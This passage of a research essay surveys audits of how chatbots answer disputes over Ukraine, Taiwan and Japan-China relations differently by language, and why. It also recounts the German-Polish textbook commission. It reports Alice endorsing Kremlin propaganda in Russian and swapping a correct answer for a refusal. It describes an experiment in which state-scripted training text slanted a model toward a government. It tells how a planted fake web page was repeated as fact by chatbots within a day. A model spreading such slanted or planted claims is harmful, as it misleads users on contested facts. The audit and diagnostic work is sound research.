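The scoring also favors Taiwan's position. An answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty to pass, and it failed automatically if it used phrases such as "One China principle", so a model would fail for correctly explaining that Beijing holds such a principle. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 each passed two fewer questions in Chinese than in English, and Ko found that answers to the Chinese questions more often included phrases like "From the perspective of the People's Republic of China". Such phrases attribute a disputed view to whoever holds it, and a designer may well want that.

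Ten questions are too few to support firm conclusions. Lim and Röttger (2026) built a larger set, better suited to detecting gaps like these, with 36,000 prompts in English and Chinese on 60 American and Chinese political issues.

### When the facts change

Alice, the Russian company Yandex's chatbot, is the clearest case of a model changing the facts. *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026) describes a test by Policy Genome, the research project Samokhodskyi founded. He asked six chatbots seven questions about Russia's war against Ukraine in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Each question concerned a claim from Russian disinformation, such as the existence of secret American bioweapon labs in Ukraine. Alice endorsed Kremlin propaganda in six of its seven Russian answers (86%). Samokhodskyi wrote in the *Kyiv Independent* that Alice told users who asked in Russian that Ukraine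 had started the war with Western backing and that the Bucha massacre was staged.

DeepSeek's figure for Russian was 29%, or two answers. Samokhodskyi's examples are calling Ukraine's Maidan revolution a "coup" and the invasion a "special military operation" for "denazification". These are mostly changes of wording, although "denazification" also falsely implies that Ukraine's government is Nazi. Samokhodskyi writes that DeepSeek was entirely accurate in English and Ukrainian. *Russia's war in Ukraine*, a Euronews report on the same test (Nilsson-Julien, 2026), describes its answers in those languages as mostly fully or partially accurate.

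The four Western chatbots never endorsed propaganda outright. Samokhodskyi criticises them for false balance, or presenting a well-supported account and an unsupported one as equally credible. He found it in 5% to 19% of answers, which would be one to four of each chatbot's 21. When asked who provoked the conflict, Grok replied that it "depends on one's perspective". The question of which country invaded is settled, but a question about who "provoked" the conflict can also be about its causes, so a fair grade would depend on the rest of Grok's answer.

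It can be hard to tell a changed fact from a changed judgement when models may only answer yes or no. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* scores how far the answers in each language agree with the consensus across all models and languages, where 1 is full agreement. The lowest scores it highlights are:

- Hungarian, 0.38: whether Transylvania was predominantly Romanian in 1918.
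- Russian, 0.31: whether population, language and culture continued in Dacia, the Roman province in what is now Romania, after the Romans withdrew.
- Russian, 0.15: whether the early contributions of Ceauşescu, Romania's communist dictator, to the population's welfare were "irrefutable".

Population figures can largely settle the question about Transylvania, but answering the one about Ceauşescu requires judging a politician. Hungarian answers also differed sharply from Romanian ones on the motives of Michael the Brave, who united three principalities in 1600. The Romanian answers conflicted with those in all the other languages on whether Moldavia and Wallachia began by breaking away from the Kingdom of Hungary.

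In July 2026 Russia Matters (2026) asked chatbots from five countries what year the Russia-Ukraine war began. Four of them, including Alice, answered 2022. Ukraine's Lapathoniia answered 2014, the year Russia seized Crimea. The date depends on what counts as the start of the war, so an auditor who marked either answer wrong would be taking a side.

### When a model refuses in only one language

Alice refused six of the seven Policy Genome questions in English and none in Russian. In Ukrainian it mostly either refused or gave the Kremlin's account. When Samokhodskyi asked in English whether the Bucha massacre was staged, Alice wrote a correct answer, then replaced it with a refusal. He recorded this on video. Alice could evidently answer correctly, but an audit that saved only the final text would have recorded an ordinary refusal.

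Other refusals don't depend on the language. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned error messages to several of Ko's questions, including whether Taiwan is a country, and Ko attributes the errors to a filter on the server. The model scored zero in both languages. Ko's scoring fails both refusals and endorsements of Beijing's claim, so the scores alone don't show whether a model refused to answer or took Beijing's side.

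A model can also refuse a question or give a set statement one time and answer normally the next. Pelevina and Mervaala (2026), in *Whose story wins?*, questioned ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Mistral about Nordic history and politics in Finnish, Swedish and English. When asked about NATO, DeepSeek sometimes gave a standard statement of China's position, occasionally in Chinese, and sometimes gave an ordinary answer. An auditor who asked only once in each language could easily mistake this variation for an effect of language.

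### When the facts stay the same but the wording changes

Two answers can contain the same facts and still leave readers with opposite impressions. In *The Language You Ask In*, Smirnov (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 the English text of a 2019 statement in which Ukrainian civil society groups set out "red lines" for the newly elected President Zelensky. He asked for one analysis in Russian and another in Ukrainian. Both were correct about when the statement appeared, what kinds of organisations had signed it and Zelensky's 73% share of the vote. But the Russian analysis described the signatories as a "quasi-elite" engaged in "ideological supervision", while the Ukrainian one described them as a "professionalized, pro-Western civic elite" acting as watchdogs.

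A fact-checker might have approved both analyses. ChatGPT was given the same document each time, so a model can produce different accounts even when it works from the same source. However, Smirnov ran only one conversation in each language and acknowledges that some of the difference could be due to chance. He does not treat the Ukrainian answer as neutral either, since its vocabulary comes from Western liberal political science.

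Papaioannou reports a similar pattern for the events of 1922 in Asia Minor, where Turkish forces defeated the Greek army and much of the Greek population fled. Greeks remember this as a catastrophe and Turks as a victory in their war of independence. The terminology, attribution of responsibility and historical framing in answers from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 all depended on the language of the prompt. The study is a qualitative comparison, so it doesn't establish how often this happens.

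Wording also matters when a model weighs arguments. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared Google's open model Gemma 3 with three open adaptations of it: Lapa and MamayLM for Ukrainian, and Saiga for Russian. For each of ten disputed claims about Ukraine and the war, the models set out two positions and gave the probability that each was right. On the analytical version of the questions in Russian, Lapa gave the factual position an average probability of 50.5%, compared with 70% for Gemma, 77.5% for MamayLM and 78% for Saiga. Lapa was therefore the most receptive to Russian claims, even though it was adapted for Ukrainian.

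Lapa and Saiga listed much the same facts about the claim that Ukraine has a "Nazi regime", but Lapa gave the factual position 30% and Saiga gave it 95%. Saiga labelled the Russian arguments propaganda, while Lapa presented them as legitimate counterarguments.

The percentages are unreliable. Asked in Russian whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, Gemma wrote that the evidence for this was "significantly stronger" but gave it only 35%. It gave 75% when the question was worded more conversationally. The audit also compared each model with the average of all four. Lapa was 9.5 points below that average in English, 12 in Ukrainian and 18.5 in Russian. The average could also have changed between languages, so these figures don't show how much Lapa's answers changed.

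Language only occasionally changed the answers in Pelevina and Mervaala's study; the choice of chatbot and the slant of the question mattered more. Asked how NATO's growing presence undermines the security of Indigenous peoples, the chatbots mostly stressed military land use and the marginalisation of local voices. Asked how it improves their security, ChatGPT and Mistral stressed better infrastructure and consultation. Answers about colonialism described what Nordic states had done to the Sámi, the Indigenous people of the far north, but largely left out the Sámi perspective. Language may have seemed to matter so little partly because the researchers didn't ask questions in any Sámi language, even though the Sámi have the strongest rival account.

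### Whose account do models prefer?

A model can also favour one nation's account whatever the query language. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on pairs of opposing national accounts of 109 historical events involving the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China. The models had to choose the correct account, or answer that both were equally correct or both misleading. The study did not compare query languages.

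The table gives the results for the 14 events between the United States and China, with three runs per event:

| Model | American account (%) | Chinese account (%) | American account, when told to be unbiased (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 81 | 19 | 83 |
| GigaChat-Max (Russian) | 71 | 14 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Chinese) | 31 | 21 | 36 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 29 | 24 | 24 |

Telling the models to be unbiased made little difference. GPT-4o mini's change from 81% to 83% was one answer out of 42. When the researchers told the models to answer as a Chinese patriot, all four chose the Chinese account at least 93% of the time. The models could follow an instruction about viewpoint, so perhaps "unbiased" was too vague to act on. Naming the country behind each account had a much larger effect on GigaChat-Max, which then chose the American account only 14% of the time and called both equally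 correct 62% of the time, up from 14%.

These preferences are not necessarily biases. The researchers wrote some of the accounts with the help of language models and did not assess which account of each event had better evidence. GPT-4o mini may have favoured the American side, or the American accounts may have been more accurate or better written.

### Where answers hold steady

Models are most consistent on some of the best-documented events. In the Romanian study, answers in all four languages agreed almost completely that the wartime Antonescu regime was responsible for crimes committed during the Holocaust in Romania, and that the Romanian lands had been part of the Ottoman Empire to varying degrees. On Crimea, all four of Kamińska and Klynina's models gave the factual position exactly 75% in the analytical Russian version, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of international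 legal documentation. Lapa never fell below 60% on Bucha, but that is still poor for a well-documented massacre. Alice's answers on Bucha also show that good documentation doesn't guarantee a correct answer in every language.

Newer models sometimes do better. GPT-5.2 passed all of Ko's questions in both languages, and Gemini 3 Pro passed nine in Chinese and ten in English, up from six and seven for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But developers have already replaced many of the models in these audits, including GPT-5.2. Most of the audits also used few wordings and few repeats:

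| Audit | Newest or best-known models | Wordings of each question | Answers to each wording in each language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4 | 1 | 1 |
| *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* | Kimi K2, Llama 4 Scout | 1, in three answer formats | 4, plus 1 at a lower temperature |
| Alali and colleagues | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 1 |
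| Ko | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Smirnov | ChatGPT 5.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Kamińska and Klynina | Gemma 3 and adaptations | 2 | 5, at temperature zero |

Kamińska and Klynina's five repeats gave identical percentages because the temperature was zero, so they add little information.

None of these audits reports separate results for Nanjing, the comfort women, the Armenian genocide or Dokdo/Takeshima, the islets that South Korea holds and Japan claims. The stance study covers Kashmir, but the models' answers changed even between English wordings. Results from one dispute are a poor guide to another, since the same models that gave mostly consistent answers on Crimea often switched sides on other disputes. Someone responsible for a chatbot's answers about the comfort women would have to test current models in Japanese, Korean and English.

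## Why the answer changes with the language

A language gap in a model's answers can come from its training text, the pages a search returns, the way it weighs pages that disagree, or post-training and the instructions around the model. A developer can narrow this down by repeating the audit with web search off and the system instructions removed. If the gap disappears, search or the instructions caused it. If the gap remains, the cause is in the model, and the training text is the first thing to check, because a model learns about an event from different pages in each language.

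### The text the model learned from

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether governments that control their country's media also influence language models through the training text. It reports five studies on China and one on 37 other countries. The studies measured how favourable answers were to a government, not what models said about the past. National narratives could plausibly reach a model in the same way, but these studies don't test that.

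They first looked for state-written text in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. They compared its Chinese documents with 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. Two documents matched if their runs of five consecutive words had a cosine similarity of at least 0.2. When no run repeats within a document, this similarity is *s*/√(*nm*), where *n* and *m* are the numbers of runs in the two documents and *s* is the number they share. A web page and an article with 500 runs each would match if they shared 100.

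About 3.1 million (1.64%) of the 189 million Chinese documents matched. That is 41 times as many documents as CulturaX has from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was 3% to 24% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, but stayed near the overall rate among those about football or the weather. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Filtering out those sites would still leave about 2.7 million matching documents, because the wording has spread across the Chinese web.

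OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training text, so the researchers tested whether the companies' models had memorised any of this material. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from CulturaX. The researchers estimated that the state-media phrases were harder to predict than the CulturaX ones, so the models had probably seen them in training rather than guessed them.

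Having seen a text doesn't mean that it changed any answers. To test this, the researchers took Llama 2 13B, a small open model with little Chinese in its training text, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates
- a random sample of the remaining Chinese web text in CulturaX.

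They then gave each version standard post-training in English and asked it 144 questions about China. In Chinese, the version trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave answers that were almost 80% of the time more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's, where 50% would mean no change. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but less so. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, as did the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web documents. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

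Post-training in English did not remove the slant from the Chinese answers. The slant also spread to other languages that share some characters or word pieces with simplified Chinese, most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese and less to Korean. If historical claims spread in the same way, Chinese text about Nanjing could change what a model tells Japanese readers. The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but they can't know how closely their experiment resembles the way companies train much larger models.

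The next study tested for the same pattern in commercial models. GPT-3.5 answered 70 questions about China in both Chinese and English, and nine research assistants judged which of the two answers was more favourable to the Chinese government. They saw both answers in the same language, without labels. They chose the answer to the Chinese version 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions unrelated to China. This control makes it unlikely that GPT-3.5 is more positive about everything in Chinese.

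Larger models had larger gaps. When a model replaced the assistants as judge, it rated the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o, and 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

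The researchers had written these questions themselves, so they repeated the test with real ones that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. They took 822 from a collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models were again more favourable in Chinese.

For the last study, the researchers chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. These include Greece and Turkey, and Hungary and Romania, but not Russia or South Korea, whose languages have too many speakers elsewhere. For each country, they asked about 134 questions in its own language and in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more often the answer in its own language was the more favourable one. For the countries with the freest press, there was little difference, or the English answer was slightly more often the more favourable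 one. The result held when the researchers replaced English with Chinese or Spanish.

This is a correlation across 37 countries, and countries with little press freedom differ from the rest in other ways. GPT-4o judged the GPT models' answers and Claude Opus judged the Claude models' answers, so each judged some of its own. The case for training text as the cause rests on the studies combined. The Llama experiment shows that state-scripted text can produce the effect, and the audits show a similar pattern in models that people use.

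The models in the paper are old now, but Waight and colleagues report that they repeated the memorisation test, the comparison of Chinese with English and the 37-country study on the newest models at the time of publication. The replication is on their companion website.

The researchers believe that the influence has so far been unintentional, but they worry that governments will start to exert it deliberately. Feng (2026) reports in *Beijing condemns Tokyo's use of AI to whitewash war crimes* that China's foreign ministry already accuses the Japanese right of doing so.

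A developer has better evidence available than these researchers had. The most direct check is to test the base model, before any post-training, in each language. Base models don't reliably answer questions, so it is better to turn the audit's questions into sentences for the model to complete, such as "The radio was invented by". If the Russian completions name Popov far more often than the English ones, the gap was there before post-training. The developer can then search the training text for each nation's usual wording.

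### The pages that a search returns

Retrieval can change an answer within a day. In *AIの回答は、中国と日本の主張のどちらを根拠にしているのか*, the journalist Furuta (2026) describes how a BBC reporter published an invented ranking of hot-dog-eating technology journalists on a personal website. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Gemini were presenting the ranking as fact.

Furuta mainly discusses *Japan's Vulnerability to Information Operations in the AI Era* (2026), an audit by the Japan Institute of International Affairs (JIIA), a think tank in Tokyo. In August 2026 the institute asked nine models about 15 diplomatic and security disputes between Japan and China, ten times each in Japanese, English and Chinese. The models had to answer yes or no, explain why and list their sources. They gave 3,976 answers and listed 26,954 web addresses.

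The institute called an answer China-leaning if it matched the position of the Chinese government or its media. The label doesn't mean that the answer was wrong. The share of China-leaning answers was 16.8% in Japanese, 21.6% in English and 33.8% in Chinese.

Each language has about 1,325 answers, but they cover only 135 combinations of model and question. If a model gave the same answer all ten times it was asked a question, those ten answers would count as one. On that pessimistic assumption, the margin of error for the 17-point gap between Chinese and Japanese is about 10 points, so the gap is probably real. The five-point gap between English and Japanese could be chance. The same models answered the same questions in each language, and accounting for that would usually make the margins smaller.

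The two models from Chinese companies, Kimi and DeepSeek, were China-leaning more than 60% of the time in Chinese. The other seven models averaged at most about 26%, compared with 33.8% for all nine. Someone choosing a single model should therefore look at that model's own figures.

The cited sources also changed with the language. 陳 (2026) reports in *日智庫：中文問AI 三成答案偏中* that 22.0% of the sources cited for questions in Chinese had addresses ending in .cn. For questions in English, Furuta counts 690 citations of Chinese state media and party newspapers among 8,471 sources, compared with 99 for nineteen major Japanese newspapers, agencies and broadcasters combined. Someone who asks in English about a dispute between China and Japan is therefore much more likely to get an answer citing Chinese state media than one citing the Japanese press.

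The institute then compared how often answers to English questions cited Japanese government websites with how often they were China-leaning:

| Question about | Cited the Japanese government (%) | China-leaning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The Senkaku Islands, which Japan holds and China claims | over 60 | 0–1 |
| The release of treated water from the Fukushima nuclear plant | over 60 | 0–1 |
| Japan's ability to strike enemy bases | over 60 | 0–1 |
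| Whether Prime Minister Takaichi's remarks on Taiwan interfered in China's affairs | 3.3 | 55.6 |
| Whether the Takaichi government's view of history shows a revival of militarism | 2.2 | 62.2 |
| Visits to the Yasukuni shrine | 24.4 | 86.7 |

Japanese ministries have detailed explanatory pages on the first three subjects but none on the Taiwan remarks, and on militarism they have only two press conference records that deny the charge. On these subjects, answers seem to follow whichever government has published more. Yasukuni, a shrine to Japan's war dead that also honours convicted war criminals, is an exception. The Japanese government has a page about the visits, and nearly a quarter of the answers cited it, yet answers on Yasukuni were the most China-leaning of all.

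Other differences between the topics could explain the pattern. In Furuta's interview *日本は「土俵にいない」* (2026), the report's author notes that answers about the treated water seldom leaned towards China, even in Chinese, and suggests that support from the International Atomic Energy Agency may be the reason. International documentation may also have kept answers about Crimea more consistent. Answering a question about a "revival of militarism" also requires a judgement, whereas more of a question about who administers an island can be answered from official records.

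A model's list of sources is weak evidence of which sources it used. The institute accessed DeepSeek through its API, which doesn't search the web, so any web addresses it listed came from the model's memory. Retrieval also can't explain its high rate of China-leaning answers in Chinese.

Some sites are missing from searches because they block AI programs. On 21 August 2026 the institute tested 52 Japanese government sites. All of them allowed the programs that build search indexes, but five blocked those that collect pretraining text, and eight, including the foreign and defence ministries, blocked those that fetch a page while a model is answering. China's foreign and defence ministries and the Xinhua news agency blocked neither kind.

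The institute tested page fetching only through Anthropic's system, and other companies' systems might get different results. Blocking can't be the whole explanation, since over 60% of the English answers about the Senkaku Islands cited the Japanese government even though the foreign ministry's site blocked fetching. Its pages could still have been in the models' pretraining data or a search index.

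None of the Japanese ministries has announced a policy of keeping AI out. The foreign ministry's website lacks the file in which sites normally state their rules for crawlers, so its block may be a side effect of security settings. Independent newspapers have a reason to block AI, because they earn nothing when a chatbot passes on their reporting. State media want to be read and don't depend on readers' payments. If newspapers keep blocking AI and state media don't, both search results and future training text will contain more state media than a fair sample of journalism would.

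A developer can test whether retrieval causes a gap between answers in different languages by saving the pages fetched for each answer and swapping them. If a question about Yasukuni gets different answers in Chinese and Japanese, the developer can ask it again in Chinese but supply the pages from the Japanese search. If the new answer matches the Japanese one, the search results caused the difference.

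### When the pages disagree

A model given the same pages in every language may still answer differently in each. A search might return a Japanese and a Korean page with conflicting accounts of who recruited the comfort women, and the model then has to weigh them. It might favour the page in the language of the question, regardless of its content. Smirnov's test of ChatGPT suggests that a model can give different answers in two languages even from a single page.

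A simple experiment can separate a model's preference for a language from its preference for a claim. The developer prepares two short documents with conflicting claims, A and B, each in both Japanese and Korean. In half the trials, the developer shows the model A in Japanese and B in Korean, and in the other half swaps the languages. The order of the documents should vary too, because a model may favour whichever comes first.

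Suppose the model adopts claim A in 70% of trials when A is in the language of the question, and in 40% when B is. The document's language then makes a difference of 30 points. The average, 55%, shows a slight preference for A regardless of language. If both figures were 90%, the model would be choosing by content alone, and any remaining gap in the live product would have to come from something else.

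If the experiment reveals a preference for the user's language, removing it altogether would be a mistake. A page in the local language may be the best source for the date of a village massacre, and the user can read it to check the answer. The preference does harm when it makes the model drop a better-supported account because that account is in another language.

### Post-training and the developer's country

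Developers also shape answers after pretraining, and some work under political rules. China has regulated public generative AI services since August 2023. In *中国におけるLLMの安全政策と検閲*, 伊藤 and 高口 (2025) explain that developers there must register their models with the government, which regulates generated content much as it does newspapers. They found that Chinese models gave clearly different answers from Western ones to a list of politically sensitive questions. So did some models that other developers had built from Chinese ones.

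Refusals are better evidence of the effects of post-training than differences between Chinese and American models, whose developers probably also used different pretraining text. When the Japan Institute of International Affairs asked about human rights abuses in Xinjiang, most models answered in every language that serious abuses were taking place. Furuta reports that Kimi denied this nine times out of ten in Chinese and refused to answer all ten times in both Japanese and English. Even if Japanese web pages are one-sided, they don't train a model to decline a question, so refusals like these more likely come from post-training or a separate filter.

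In Chinese, DeepSeek denied the abuses nine times out of ten in July 2026, but only once in August. Because the version tested had no web search, the institute attributes the change to the model itself. An audit of a commercial model can therefore go out of date in a month, even if the model's name stays the same.

Developers can also change the slant of a model that someone else trained. Namazu, which the Japanese company Sakana AI built on Kimi K2.6, gave fewer China-leaning answers than Kimi in all three languages. In Japanese, the rate was 18.7%, compared with 40.0% for Kimi. Namazu still gave more China-leaning answers than Claude or the newer Gemini. The comparison suggests that a developer can reduce a slant without repeating pretraining, but it doesn't show which of Sakana's changes reduced it.

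Testing a model shows more about how it will answer than its developer's country does. In Salnikov and colleagues' tests, two American models differed more from each other than one of them did from a Chinese model.

System instructions can have just as large an effect, and a company can change them overnight. Waight and colleagues mention that xAI acknowledged in 2025 that a change to Grok's response software had steered the chatbot towards a particular political topic. A developer who sees a sudden change in a model's answers should check what was deployed that day before looking at the training text.

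### What researchers still can't explain

None of these causes fully explains why Popov gained so much in Russian and Paulescu nothing in Romanian. The amount of text, which *Same question, different history* estimated from the size of Wikipedia articles, did not account for the effect, although more text about Popov in Russian would be the obvious explanation.

The wording of training text may matter as well as the amount. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, repeats its main ideas in consistent phrases, and writes in a language that has little other training text and few speakers abroad. In their Llama experiment, scripted articles had more effect than the same number of unscripted ones on the same topics. Consistent phrasing could be the reason, but the scripted articles may also have praised the government more.

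An experiment on a small open model could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could write Romanian documents that credit Paulescu with insulin, vary their number and how uniform their wording is, and continue the model's pretraining on each set. They would then ask who discovered insulin in Romanian, English and Russian. If 1,000 documents with the same key sentence had more effect than 10,000 varied ones, repeated wording would matter more than the number of documents.

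If the language of the answer turns out to matter more than the language of the question, a developer could have the model draft every answer in one language and translate it. Waight and colleagues point out that translating behind the scenes would hide the differences between languages without removing the influence of state media. Every user would then get the same slant, and comparing answers across languages would no longer reveal it.

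Until researchers settle these points, a developer has to work from what the model does when one part of the system changes at a time:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The gap disappears with search off | Retrieval | Exchange the pages fetched in each language |
| The gap remains when every language gets the same conflicting pages | The model favours pages in the user's language, or its training text favours one account | Swap the languages of the pages |
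| The base model already has the gap | Pretraining text | Search that text for each nation's usual wording |
| The gap appears only after post-training | Post-training examples or rewards | Compare the examples in each language |
| The model refuses, or gives a set statement, in one language only | Post-training or a filter | Record the answer as the model writes it, before any filter acts |
| Answers change suddenly with search off | A new model version or new system instructions | Compare the versions before and after the change |
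| The gap disappears with a second translation | The wording of the question | Correct the translation and repeat the audit |

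## How French, German and Polish historians agreed on shared texts

A developer who knows why a model answers differently in German and Polish still has to decide what the two answers should contain. Historians have worked on that problem for decades in joint textbook commissions, where historians and teachers from two or more countries review or write school history together. West German and Polish historians began theirs in 1972, and most of them had lived through the war they had to describe. They negotiated in private, but *Transnationale Wissenschafts- und Verhandlungskultur* (Strobel, 2015) reconstructs the talks from archives, transcripts and interviews. Strobel isn't a detached observer, since he was also the German secretary of a textbook that grew out of the commission's work.

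### Who sat on the commission and who sent them

German and Polish historians had little contact in the 1950s and 1960s. Enno Meyer, a West German schoolteacher who had been a soldier on the Eastern Front, tried to start a discussion in 1956 with a set of theses about schoolbooks. He pointed out, for example, that Germans focused on what Jews had suffered in the war and overlooked what the occupiers had done to Poles. But the Cold War prevented official talks for many years, as Porta Polonica's *The German-Polish Textbook Commission* recounts.

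The mandate eventually came from the West German and Polish national commissions for UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture. The commissions' presidents discussed a mutual review of history and geography books in 1970. That December, the two governments signed the Warsaw Treaty, in which West Germany accepted Poland's western border. Historians, geographers, educators and textbook publishers met in Warsaw in February 1972.

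The German and Polish historians could only make recommendations. In their preface to the final text, which appears in full in *Die deutsch-polnischen Schulbuchempfehlungen* (Mertineit, Hupka and Graßmann, 1977), they acknowledged that lasting success depended on the education authorities.

A small group, the presidium, ran the commission. It had about five to seven people from each country. They chose new members themselves, served without time limits and met at least twice a year. Strobel thinks this continuity built trust but left little room for new ideas. Governments followed the commission's work closely. Marian Wojciechowski, one of the Polish historians, reported on meetings to his foreign ministry, and from 1982 an official of the Polish education ministry regularly attended the presidium.

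The commission still exists. The Georg Eckert Institute's *The Joint German-Polish Textbook Commission* lists 13 members from each country, now including schoolteachers.

### From schoolbook reviews to a joint text

Each delegation began by reviewing the other country's schoolbooks. In April 1973 the Polish historians complained that West German books blamed Poles and Czechs for the removal of Germans after the war, and didn't mention that Germany had expelled Poles during the occupation. Meyer found that Polish books repeatedly referred to a German "drive to the East" and presented West Germany as the armed wing of the United States. Criticising a schoolbook was easier than criticising a colleague's research, although Wojciechowski had written one of the books Meyer examined.

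For the years after 1945, the historians added a step in which each side wrote an account of its own country's recent history and the other side commented on it. Gerard Labuda, a Polish member, called these accounts "wish lists". The Germans wanted more in the Polish account about the Catholic Church and about how Poland differed from other socialist countries. The Poles wanted more in the German account about militarism and about West Germans who hoped to change the border. The historians then looked for what the accounts had in common, turned it into joint text where they could, and postponed the rest.

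The German and Polish historians also left the most difficult periods until last. Even so, the postwar text went through several rounds of drafts and counter-drafts. In April 1975 they settled on a version in talks that ran into the night, but the Polish leadership withdrew its agreement the next morning. The two sides reached a final agreement that autumn. In April 1976, at their ninth conference, they edited 26 recommendations on history for publication in both languages.

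### What they did when they couldn't agree

One solution was to write down both accounts and explain the difference. The commission did this for medieval Silesia, a region now mostly in Poland. West German schoolbooks often dated Silesia's separation from the Polish political community to 1163, when it accepted the emperor as its feudal overlord. Polish books dated it to 1325–1348, when the Silesian duchies came under the kings of Bohemia.

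The recommendation traces this difference to different ideas of what made a territory Polish. German historians relied mainly on Western European feudal law, while Polish historians usually treated the land as the property of Poland's ruling dynasty, the Piasts, and considered feudal ties secondary. This is an attributed difference, meaning a disagreement stated along with who holds each view. The explanation makes it much more useful than the two dates alone.

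The historians made less progress on the Teutonic Order, the German crusaders who conquered Prussia in the thirteenth century. They noted that Polish schoolbooks stressed the Order's military expansion, while West German ones stressed its missionary and civilising work. They listed the events that any account should cover, from the conquest to 1525, and wrote that the subject needed more study.

A special conference in Toruń in 1974 had failed to bring the two sides closer. Afterwards the German historian Gotthold Rhode complained that the editor of the planned Polish edition of the conference papers had translated the Teutonic Order's name in the German papers as *Zakon Krzyżacki*. Polish historians used this term in their own work, but Rhode considered it derogatory. A translator can introduce one nation's view by using the familiar name, as with the audit questions about 1948.

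Strobel suspects the Polish historians also needed a symbolic subject on which to refuse compromise, because critics at home accused them of giving in too easily.

The presidium openly disagreed once more in 1981. West Germany's education ministers had decided that large maps should show the German borders of 1937, which included land that was now Polish. In a joint communiqué, the Polish members criticised the decision, while the German members said it was a political question that the commission could not discuss. Strobel found no other communiqué up to 1990 in which the two sides set out different positions.

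### Other words for "expulsion"

The recommendation about the Germans who had lived in what became western Poland caused the most anger in West Germany. The usual German word for their removal is *Vertreibung*, "expulsion". Wojciechowski called the word emotional and untrue, and another Polish historian argued that the victorious powers had a right to move the Germans out. Georg Eckert, who led the German side until his death in 1974, replied that German schoolbooks could not leave out something that had affected millions of people.

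In October 1974 the historians needed an extra day in Warsaw to find a solution. They replaced the single word with four stages:

- evacuation and flight before the end of the war
- the ordering out of Germans who had stayed
- forced resettlement under an Allied agreement, between 1945 and 1947
- individual departures in later years, mainly to rejoin relatives.

The historians did not drop the word completely, but kept it as a description of what West Germans said. They write in a later sentence that in West Germany all these people were called *Heimatvertriebene*, "people expelled from their homeland". They add that some of these people claimed a right to their homeland, and that Poles saw these groups as a stronghold of people who wanted to change the border.

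In some ways the four stages are more accurate than the one word, because they distinguish people who fled the fighting from people the authorities removed. They are also milder. The recommendation mentions "great losses" during the flight but gives no number, and it mentions no deaths among those removed later.

Both sides claimed success. The Polish leaders told their foreign ministry that the word "expulsion" did not appear in the text. Rhode told a member of the West German parliament that it went far beyond anything in Polish schoolbooks.

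Markiewicz, the Polish chair, recalled three decades later that the dispute had nearly broken up the commission. Strobel isn't sure it was that serious, since this was one of the first postwar topics on which the historians agreed. The criticism that followed may have made them remember the talks as harder than they were. The argument continued despite the compromise. At a conference in 1987, a Polish participant again called the word too emotional, and some of the Germans answered that it stood for the experience of ten million people. German schoolbooks still use it, though Strobel notes that they now also cover the forced migration of other peoples.

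### What the recommendations left out

The historians wrote nothing about the German-Soviet pact of August 1939, in which Hitler and Stalin secretly divided Poland. Their recommendation on the years before the war discusses the German-Polish non-aggression declaration of 1934 and then Hitler's decision to attack in 1939. The next recommendation covers the German occupation but not the Soviet occupation of eastern Poland. It also doesn't mention Katyn, where the Soviet secret police shot Polish officers in 1940.

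According to Porta Polonica, any reference to the pact would have brought a sharp Soviet reaction and certainly ended the commission's work. The same applied to the Katyn massacre, which the official version blamed on the Germans. The Soviet government admitted responsibility only on 13 April 1990. According to *Problem katyński w podręcznikach polskich i sowieckich w XX wieku*, a comparison of Polish and Soviet schoolbooks, Polish books of the communist period generally omitted the massacre.

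The recommendation on borders also omits the land that the Soviet Union took from Poland, although its figures imply the loss. It lists Poland's area as about 389,000 square kilometres in 1939 and 312,000 after the war, including about 104,000 gained from Germany and Danzig. Poland must therefore have lost about 181,000 square kilometres elsewhere (389,000 + 104,000 − 312,000). The historians certainly knew about this, since one of the Germans, Jörg Hoensch, had written to Eckert in 1972 about Poland's unexpectedly harsh losses in the east.

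The recommendation on the occupation also praises the Warsaw ghetto uprising without mentioning the murder of Poland's Jews. Strobel explains that national minorities were a taboo subject in the Soviet sphere. Markiewicz told him that if the commission had neglected Jewish history, it had done so unconsciously.

Strobel could not establish whether the two sides had explicitly agreed on what to leave out, but he suspects a tacit understanding. Wojciechowski had hinted publicly in 1974 that topics directly involving the Soviet Union would cause difficulties. Readers got only a general note that conferences starting in 1977 would discuss the many difficult problems of 1933–1945.

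### Did diplomacy cost too much?

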